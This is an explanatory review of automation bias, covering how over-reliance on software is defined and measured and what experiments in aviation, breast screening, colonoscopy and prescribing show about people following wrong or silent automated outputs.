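# Automation bias: why people trust software that is wrong, and what it means for public health apps

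## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a software output instead of checking for oneself. People who do this may act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the software gave no alert. Psychologists first studied it in aviation, then in medicine, and more recently among people who take advice from artificial intelligence.

A case from a San Francisco hospital shows how automation bias can happen. A nurse had an electronic order to give 39 pills of the antibiotic Septra to a 16-year-old boy who had come in for a colonoscopy. That seemed like a lot to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy and she decided not to. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scan confirmed 39. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the pills. Hours later he had a seizure and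 stopped breathing, but he survived. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, described a conversation with the nurse for The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016). He thinks people defer to technology because they are "so used to it being righter than we are".

*Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, a review of the book that the episode led Wachter to write, traces the mistake to when someone entered the order in the electronic record. The barcode could therefore only confirm the wrong number. The nurse was right to doubt it, and asking the head nurse would have been a better check.

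### The terms and where they came from

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues described automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". Later papers still repeat this definition, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes it in full. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. This one usually works because the software is usually right, but it leads to two kinds of mistake when the software is wrong. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as the nurse did. An omission error is missing a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, a doctor might prescribe two drugs that interact badly and assume they are safe together because no warning appears on the screen.

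Automation complacency, a related problem, means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. Researchers used to study it separately from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap, with attention playing the central role. The two are hardest to tell apart in omission errors, where failing to check the system is much the same as failing to check the patient or the aircraft.

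Both terms describe a mental process or its absence, which no one can observe directly. Experimenters instead count cases of over-reliance, which means accepting software outputs when they are wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting outputs when they are right, and psychologists call it algorithm aversion when it stems from distrust of algorithms. Over-reliance is evidence of automation bias but not proof, because a user can check a wrong output conscientiously, reason badly, and still agree with it.

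The idea of automation bias took shape in the 1990s. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed to automate cockpits because human error was behind so many accidents. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the possibility that decision aids might remove some human errors but introduce new ones. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on part of that work, already mentioned nuclear power and medical diagnosis as fields that were automating in the same way.

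Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, searched several fields with healthcare in mind and found 74 relevant studies among 13,821 papers. The medical studies mostly concern decision support systems, which give a professional an alert, a score or a recommendation but leave the decision to that person. Experiments in which AI gives the advice surged around 2020, according to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It is not yet known whether chatbots make automation bias worse than older software did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the idea as plausible because fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than an answer deserves,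 but it found no study that tested this directly.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of following its advice. The two often go together, but people can rely on a system they distrust or reject advice from one they trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that following the advice is the best option available. Another customer might trust the adviser in general but turn down one recommendation. The nurse in San Francisco had doubts about the dose and gave it anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can also rely on a system to save time and reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. In Skitka's flight-simulation experiment,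 students who underestimated the reliability of their automated aid still made errors by following it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. For example, a program that is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often for unusual patients, so a doctor who assumes 95% accuracy for such a patient trusts it too much.

Questionnaires are therefore a poor guide to over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance on AI. Twenty of them collected ratings such as trust, confidence and usefulness alongside behavioural data, and the review concludes that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI appropriately. By the same reasoning, a survey that finds high trust in a health app does not show whether anyone behaves differently because of it.

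### Four outcomes and a worked example

A software output is right or wrong, and the user follows it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes. (Silence counts as an output here. If a prescribing program shows no warning and the doctor carries on, the doctor has followed it.)

Suppose the software is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. The user follows 6 of the 10 wrong outputs and rejects 9 of the 90 right ones.

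| | User follows the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Software is right (90 cases) | Correct reliance: 81 | Under-reliance: 9 |
| Software is wrong (10 cases) | Over-reliance: 6 | Correct rejection: 4 |

The user accepted 6 of the 10 wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and rejected 9 of the 90 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. An overall agreement rate hides both figures. This user agreed with the software in 87 of the 100 cases. A second user who accepted all 10 wrong outputs and 77 of the right ones would also agree in 87 cases, but with an over-reliance rate of 100%. Overall agreement is still a common statistic, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 8 of their 22 studies.

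The rates can also mislead about which kind of error causes more mistakes. Suppose the questions are all yes-or-no, so that rejecting a wrong output yields the right answer. The user then gets 85 of the 100 cases right, compared with 90 for someone who always followed the software. The 60% over-reliance rate accounts for six of the user's 15 mistakes, and the 10% under-reliance rate accounts for nine.

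Whether always following the software is the better policy depends on what kind of errors it makes, a point Schemmer and colleagues take from earlier work on automation. If the errors are random and give no clue to their presence, a person who is less accurate than the software does best by always following it, and will then have an over-reliance rate of 100%. If the errors follow a pattern that people can learn to spot, judging case by case can be more accurate than either the software or the person alone. A high over-reliance rate therefore does not by itself show carelessness, because the user may have had no means of noticing the errors. The nurse did have a means of noticing, since the 39 pills filled half a cup.

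### Why a comparison without software is necessary

The table does not show that the software caused the six errors, because people also make mistakes unaided, and the cases the software gets wrong may well be hard for them too. An experimenter needs a control group that works through the same cases without the software. If this group gets 2 of the 10 cases wrong, then 2 of the 6 errors would have happened anyway and only 4 are due to the software.

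The control group is just as useful for the remaining 90 cases. Say its members get 20 of those wrong, while the user with software gets 9 wrong. The software has then cut total errors from 22 to 15, but it has also caused 4 errors that people would not have made on their own. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know both results.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) shows why errors made with faulty software should be compared with errors made without software. In the experiment, 120 medical students prescribed for invented patients with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts at all. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, students missed it in 77.8% of scenarios, but they also missed 49.1% with no software, so well over half of the misses would have happened anyway. After a false alert, students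 left out a safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% without software, so the false alerts caused nearly all of those errors. Without the no-software comparison, the two problems would have looked about the same size.

### Measures that start from a first answer

Researchers can also learn what people would have done on their own by asking them first. The participant answers, sees the advice, and answers again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor design because it began in research on how people take advice from one another. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them used some version of it.

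The simplest measure is how often people change their answer after seeing advice. This "switch fraction" separates influence from agreement, but it counts good and bad switches alike. A stricter measure counts only the cases in which people abandon a correct first answer for wrong advice, which medical researchers call negative consultations. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this to measure automation bias in *Stuck on Suggestions*, where pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and reported a rate of about 7%. Participants gave their two answers at least two weeks apart. The gap keeps them from simply remembering their first answer, but it also adds some noise, since an expert who looks at the same image twice may give two different estimates even without advice.

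Schemmer and colleagues propose a pair of measures, one for each direction in which advice can go wrong:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person ended up with the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person ended up with the right answer.

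Suppose that in the earlier example of 100 cases, the user's first answers match the control group's, with 2 errors on the 10 cases where the software is wrong and 20 errors on the other 90. Suppose also that the user never changes an answer the software agrees with. The user kept 4 of the 8 correct first answers that were followed by wrong advice, so relative self-reliance is 50%. The user corrected 11 of the 20 wrong first answers that were followed by correct advice, so relative AI reliance is 55%. A user who always judged the advice correctly would score 100% on both.

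Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need to be read together, as the results of Schemmer and colleagues show. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that received advice without an explanation, people switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when their own was wrong and the advice was right (relative AI reliance). When their own answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept it 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance) and switched 28.1% of the time. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people switched almost as often for wrong advice as for right advice, so they mostly kept their first answer whether or not the advice was good. The gap was wider in a second group, which saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted in the review. These participants switched 38.9% of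 the time for right advice and about 30.6% for wrong advice. Average trust ratings were almost the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

The classifier behind the advice was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of the advice would be wrong. Researchers have good reason to do this, because with a realistic error rate each participant would see only two or three wrong outputs. However, people in such experiments get much worse advice than they would in practice, and they may become warier as a result.

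The two measures leave out every case in which the person's first answer and the advice agree, which is 72 of the 100 cases in the worked example. Schemmer and colleagues drop these cases on purpose, since nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed with the advice was relying on it. But the dropped cases include those where a wrong output confirms a wrong first answer and the person stops looking. They would also include many omission errors, because a user who has noticed no problem agrees with software that flags none.

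Requiring an answer before the advice appears creates another difficulty, because automation bias means skipping one's own search for evidence, and this design makes people do at least some of that search. The nurse saw the order first and never worked out her own dose to compare with it. Experiments that show the advice from the start are closer to her situation, but only 4 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis included one, and such experiments need a separate control group to show what the advice changed.

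Where the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates the share of tumour cells at 40%, the software gives 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so moving halfway towards a wrong number gives the same weight as moving halfway towards a right one. A high weight is also not necessarily a sign of bias. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally rational, but that people on average move only about 30% of the way.

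The weight is also undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, a first answer of 50, advice of 52 and a final answer of 46 give a weight of −2. Many researchers change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can hide how strongly some people reacted.

Because researchers use many different measures, two studies that both report "reliance" may have counted different things. Their percentages cannot be compared without checking how each study defined the term.

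Existing measures of automation bias are hard to apply to chatbots because they assume a single output that a person can accept or reject, and a known right answer to score it against. A chatbot conversation may run to twenty turns. The user may accept one claim in a reply and doubt the next, or adopt the chatbot's framing of the problem without adopting any particular recommendation. Some questions, such as whether to change careers, have no right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final text, planting errors in controlled studies, and recording whether users verify anything, such as by clicking on a source. Recording verification comes closest to measuring the careful checking that automation bias replaces, but it would miss some cases. In earlier experiments that Lyell and colleagues cite, some people looked at all the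 information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

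## Why people miss problems the software does not flag

Omission errors often develop slowly. For example, a hospital ward might get a new monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's oxygen level falls. At first the nurse checks on patients as often as before, and each time finds that the monitor has missed nothing. The visits begin to seem unnecessary, and there is plenty of other work, so the nurse goes round every hour instead of every twenty minutes, and after some months only when the alarm sounds. This does no harm while the monitor works. But if a sensor comes loose and a patient's oxygen then falls, the alarm does not sound and the nurse does not come.

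A silent failure like this is harder to notice than a wrong recommendation, which puts something on the screen that may look odd, as the order for 39 pills did to the nurse in San Francisco. Silence looks the same whether all is well or the software has failed, which is also why users of some contact-tracing apps did not realise the apps had stopped working.

### The attention model

Parasuraman and Manzey explain this process with a model based on limited attention. In the experiments they reviewed for *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people became complacent when they had several tasks and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. Someone who has to steer, talk on the radio and watch a gauge will probably neglect the gauge first if a computer is also monitoring it.

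In the model, how much attention people give the raw evidence depends on the person (for example, how far they trust technology in general), the situation (how much else they have to do) and the automation (how reliable it has been). These influences change with experience. If someone gives the evidence little attention and the software works, they have one more reason to do the same next time. Noticing a failure makes them more watchful, at least for a while.

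People's attention can also lapse while they are looking at the correct gauge, so that they don't take in what it shows. This could explain why some people in earlier experiments looked at all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice improves most skills because people see their mistakes and correct them. But when software fails once in 100 cases, people practicing with it find that checking was unnecessary in the other 99. If the one failure is silent and the person has stopped checking, they may never learn of it. More practice can therefore make the problem worse.

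### When checking is worth the cost

Checking takes time and effort, so doing less of it is not always a mistake. As a rule, checking pays when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and c is the cost of checking. The loss and the cost have to be in the same units, such as minutes or money.

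Suppose that p is 0.05, q is 0.8, L is 100 and c is 3. The expected benefit of a check is 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4, which is more than 3, so the user should check. If the user believes that p is only 0.02, the benefit seems to be 1.6 and checking stops. The other quantities can tip the balance too:

| Situation | p | q | L | c | Expected benefit | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
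| User believes errors are rarer | 0.02 | 0.8 | 100 | 3 | 1.6 | It seems not to |
| User is busier, so a check costs more | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Evidence is hard to read, so checks catch less | 0.05 | 0.5 | 100 | 3 | 2.5 | No |

A careful user can easily arrive at the mistaken estimate of 0.02. Checks catch 80% of errors, so someone who checks every output will notice an error in about 4% of cases. After 50 outputs, they have a 40% chance of having noticed at most one error, which would suggest an error rate of 2% or less. If they then stop checking, they won't collect the evidence that could correct the estimate.

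Checking little is reasonable when the user has estimated these quantities about right and checking isn't worth the effort. Few people need to double-check a spelling program before texting a friend. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, cite researchers who defend some professionals on the same grounds. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon argued that operators may know a tool is imperfect and still depend on it, to save mental effort for other tasks. Neville Moray objected that the word "complacency" blames operators for what are often faults in the tools.

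Rarely checking the software is a bias when these quantities justify checking it more often. Users may apply the software's average error rate to an unusual case where it is much less reliable, or never consider the error rate. The loss can also fall on someone other than the user. If a missed diagnosis is a loss of 100 for the patient but only 20 for the doctor, the benefit of a check in the starting case falls from 4 to 0.8 for the doctor. In the third row of the table, however, the user is right not to check, and the remedy is to give them more time.

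### Missed events in a flight simulator

The rule depends on people weighing benefits and drawbacks, at least roughly. A 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

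Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The other half had only the ordinary instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers told the first group beforehand that the aid was highly reliable but not infallible, and that the instruments were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid gave a wrong instruction on another six events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of those instructions (65%) although the instruments contradicted them.

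Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, their advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed on about 20% of events.

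The students underestimated the aid, so too much faith in it does not explain the misses. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They therefore overestimated p in the rule and had more reason to check than the facts warranted. Perhaps checking seemed to take a lot of effort while they were busy with the joystick, and a missed gauge in a laboratory does no real harm. But their tracking should have improved if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, and it did not improve significantly. They also reported working just as hard as the students without the aid.

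Skitka also gave Aviation Today some social explanations. People tend to make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and they feel less responsible for a task they share. Skitka and colleagues think people may treat a computer as another member of the team. This could explain why students who doubted the aid still relied on it to monitor the gauges, although the experiment did not test the idea separately.

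### Mammograms that the software left unmarked

Breast screening shows whether experts make omission errors too. From the late 1990s, many clinics used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for the person reading it to check. The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. One such program, R2 ImageChecker, detected about 90% of cancers but placed an average of about two marks per case. Nearly all the marks were false alarms, but a mammogram with no marks was a fairly good sign that the woman did not have cancer.

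In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers 60 cases with the program's output. Thirty of the cases were cancers, chosen so that the program missed 20 of them, either by marking the wrong place or by marking nothing. The readers recalled only 52% of the cancer cases for further tests. To check whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers asked 19 other readers to look at them without the program. These readers recalled 68% of the cancer cases.

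| Correct decisions | Readers with the program | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases left unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The 25-point gap for unmarked cancers probably overstates the program's effect. The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers with the program also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, though that difference could be due to chance. If they were generally more reluctant to recall anyone, that might account for about 9 of the 25 points. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays, but when they are left out, the rates are still 33% with the program and 54% without it.

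The readers had reason to expect better from the program. All 20 had used it in an earlier trial, where it left about ten cases unmarked in each set of 60, and only one or two of those were cancers. In the new set, it left 27 cases unmarked, and nine were cancers. Nobody had told the readers about the change. Of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

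Alberdi and colleagues argued in their 2009 paper that not looking properly is only one possible cause of an omission error. A reader may find something ambiguous and take the absence of a mark as evidence that it is harmless, although the program's designers never meant it to be used for diagnosis. Readers may also become stricter about which women they recall. The program's marks lead to extra recalls, and a clinic can follow up only so many women, so readers may start to demand stronger signs of cancer before recalling someone whose images have no marks. This can be sensible, and may even reduce the total number of missed cancers, while causing readers to miss some that they would have caught alone. It can also happen when readers distrust the program. The table fits this explanation fairly well, since readers with the program correctly dismissed more of the normal cases but also missed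 more cancers.

Half of the women in the experiment had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening, so its percentages do not apply to clinics. The earlier British trial included a smaller share of cancer cases, and its 50 readers did about equally well, on average, with and without the program. But Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial and found that the program helped readers who were less good at telling cancers from normal cases and hindered those who were better at it.

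Records from American clinics were also disappointing. Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 that clinics which adopted such software recalled more healthy women, without a clear increase in the share of cancers they detected. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and recalled healthy women at almost the same rate. Those who worked both ways detected a smaller share of cancers when they used the software. We cannot tell from clinic records whether missing marks caused particular errors, but the records give little sign that the software's benefits outweighed any such errors.

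### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

If people search less when software is helping them, they might keep searching less when it is off. This would be a loss of skill, or deskilling, rather than automation bias in the strict sense, because there is no output to rely on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot polyps (growths in the bowel).

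The clinics were taking part in a trial in which the AI was switched on or off depending on the date. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined with it switched off. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

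The fall may have had other causes. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. Zhou also notes that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. These data would have helped show whether the doctors were searching less. The doctors found practically as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and these matter more for cancer risk.

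There is some evidence that doctors search less while the AI is on. Budzyń et al. and Zhou both cite an experiment in which doctors watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less when they had AI assistance. But they might also have moved their eyes less because the AI directed them efficiently to the right place.

In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI on. This was better than the 22.4% with it off during the same period, but no better than the 28.4% before the clinics had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look more useful than it is by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. Zhou cites a review of 44 of those trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Zhou points out that testing the suggestion would require finding out whether the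 doctors in each comparison group had used AI before.

A larger study found no deskilling. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline over time, and doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the centre introduced AI kept a higher detection rate even in the rooms without it. Okumura and colleagues think these doctors may have learned from the AI.

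This study was also observational and came from a single centre. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues say that research on deskilling varies too much in periods, patients and methods to support definite conclusions. The Polish result is a good reason to run a proper trial, but it does not establish that AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy.

### The MASAI trial of AI in breast screening

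Newer AI has done much better in breast screening than the older software. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading work and found 29% more cancers.

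The trial thus deliberately reduced human checking, mostly where the software gave a low risk score for cancer. This follows the checking rule, because a second reading is less useful when p is small. But if the software gives a low score to a woman who has cancer, only one radiologist sees her images, and no mark draws attention to the tumour.

If such misses had been common, more women in the AI group should have been diagnosed with cancer between screenings. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted these "interval cancers" over two years and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a rate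 more than 20% higher, and the upper limit of 1.18 meets that standard.

A difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41), so it does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University still lists "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" among the findings, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI-supported screening reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%.

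The evidence for better detection at screening is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer avoided an unnecessary recall. Most of the improvement came from additional cancers found at screening, and the rest from fewer interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI group may still have missed some tumours because the software did not mark them. The trial did not count those errors separately, but any there were did not cancel out the gain in detection.

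## Why people follow recommendations that are wrong

Many people accept wrong recommendations, even though these are easier to notice than silent failures. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

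| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

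Nobody rated the mammograms without advice, so part of the gap may exist because the 12 cases with wrong advice were harder. But difficulty alone would not push people towards one particular wrong answer, and inexperienced radiologists were more likely than experienced ones to follow the advice when the suggested rating was too high.

The experiment measured how far people followed wrong advice, not why. There are at least five possible reasons, and each suggests a different way to reduce the errors:

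| Explanation | What the user does | What should help if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Starts from the suggested answer and moves too little away from it | Showing the advice only after the user has answered |
| Confirmation | Looks mostly for evidence that fits the suggestion | Getting the user to look for contrary evidence |
| Deference | Assumes that the system is the better judge | Giving the user a lower opinion of the system |
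| Shared responsibility | Feels less answerable for a decision the system helped to make | Making the user alone answerable |
| Saving effort | Does not do the work of proving the system wrong | Making it easier to check |

### Anchoring on the suggested answer

People who start from a number tend to stay too close to it, a bias psychologists call anchoring. A radiologist who sees that the software rated a mammogram "category 4" might ask whether 3 or 5 would fit better and never seriously consider 2. If anchoring were the main reason people follow wrong advice, radiologists who rated the mammogram before seeing the advice should do much better than those who saw the advice first.

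In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues showed radiologists an AI's advice either before or after they made their own rating. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. When the advice came first, radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When it came after their own rating, they gave up a correct rating for the altered one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

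The order therefore made little difference. The first figure is probably a little too high for a fair comparison, since it can include mistakes the radiologists would have made without advice. With so few cases and only six readers, the study could have missed a real difference of about ten points, so anchoring may still play some part, though it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Pesapane and colleagues call the second kind of error "anchoring-related", which is a bit confusing. If radiologists who have already rated an image are anchored on anything, it should be their own rating. Giving up that rating for the software's looks more like deference.

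### Looking for evidence that fits

Someone with a suggested answer in mind may look mostly for signs that support it, a tendency called confirmation bias. This could easily happen when a radiologist reads an image with an AI suggestion beside it, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) notes that direct evidence from breast imaging is limited.

A task about treatment provides better evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give an invented drug to patients with an invented disease. The physicians saw 60 patients, one at a time, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity.

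The AI's classification was wrong. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, a difference of 50 percentage points, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 out of 100. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

The physicians' own decisions helped hide the AI's mistake. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients would recover in the "high" group and 14 in the "low" group. A physician who looked only at how many patients recovered in each group would conclude that the AI had been right. To find the error, physicians had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

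In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians still treated 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero.

This time, counting all the recoveries would have shown that the AI was wrong, because about 21 patients in each group got better. But about 16 "high" patients recovered after taking the drug, compared with about 8 "low" patients, because physicians gave it to more of the "high" patients. Physicians who remembered the drug's apparent successes and forgot the untreated patients would again have found support for the classification. Physicians who treated more of the "low" patients also tended to think the drug worked better for that group (r = 0.57). That fits the explanation, although physicians may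 also have prescribed more because they already believed in the drug.

In both experiments, the ratings for "high" patients were close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. Some physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered rather than how much the drug helped. This would explain why they overrated a useless drug, but not why they rated it about 20 points higher for one group.

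Vinas and colleagues also consider that following the AI may have been sensible. Physicians learn to work within established classifications and to challenge them only with good reason. Here they knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or validated. But the researchers argue that this might excuse only the prescriptions, not the effectiveness ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

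The physicians have a better defence in the first experiment than this reply allows. If a physician treats 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, the two recovery rates will differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time by chance. Sixty patients were therefore too few to rule out a modest difference between the groups, but enough to suggest that the drug in the second experiment was far less effective than the physicians reported.

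### Treating the system as the better judge

Deference is clearest when someone works out an answer and then drops it because the software disagrees. In a pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, saw fictitious AI advice, and could then change their answers. On everyday cases, where the advice was right, correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. On cases where the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, and correct decisions about the patient's care fell by 29 points.

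The doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points on the cases with wrong advice. Many seem to have taken the AI's answer as evidence that they had been wrong. If they had followed the AI only to save effort, they would have had little reason to feel more confident.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained why they had changed a rating after seeing AI output. Their answers were split fairly evenly between cases where the AI output drew their attention to something they had overlooked, cases where they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, and cases where the reason was something else or unclear. When they kept the rating and changed only their confidence in it, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. These answers suggest that trainees can change a rating because they looked at the image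 again as well as because they deferred to the AI, though people don't always know why they changed their minds.

If deference is the main cause, people with a low opinion of the system should follow it less. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Those who thought it more reliable did not follow its classification significantly more closely, and neither did those with a more positive attitude to AI in general. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people may hold attitudes they do not report. It may also be that attitudes matter less than the presence of a suggestion.

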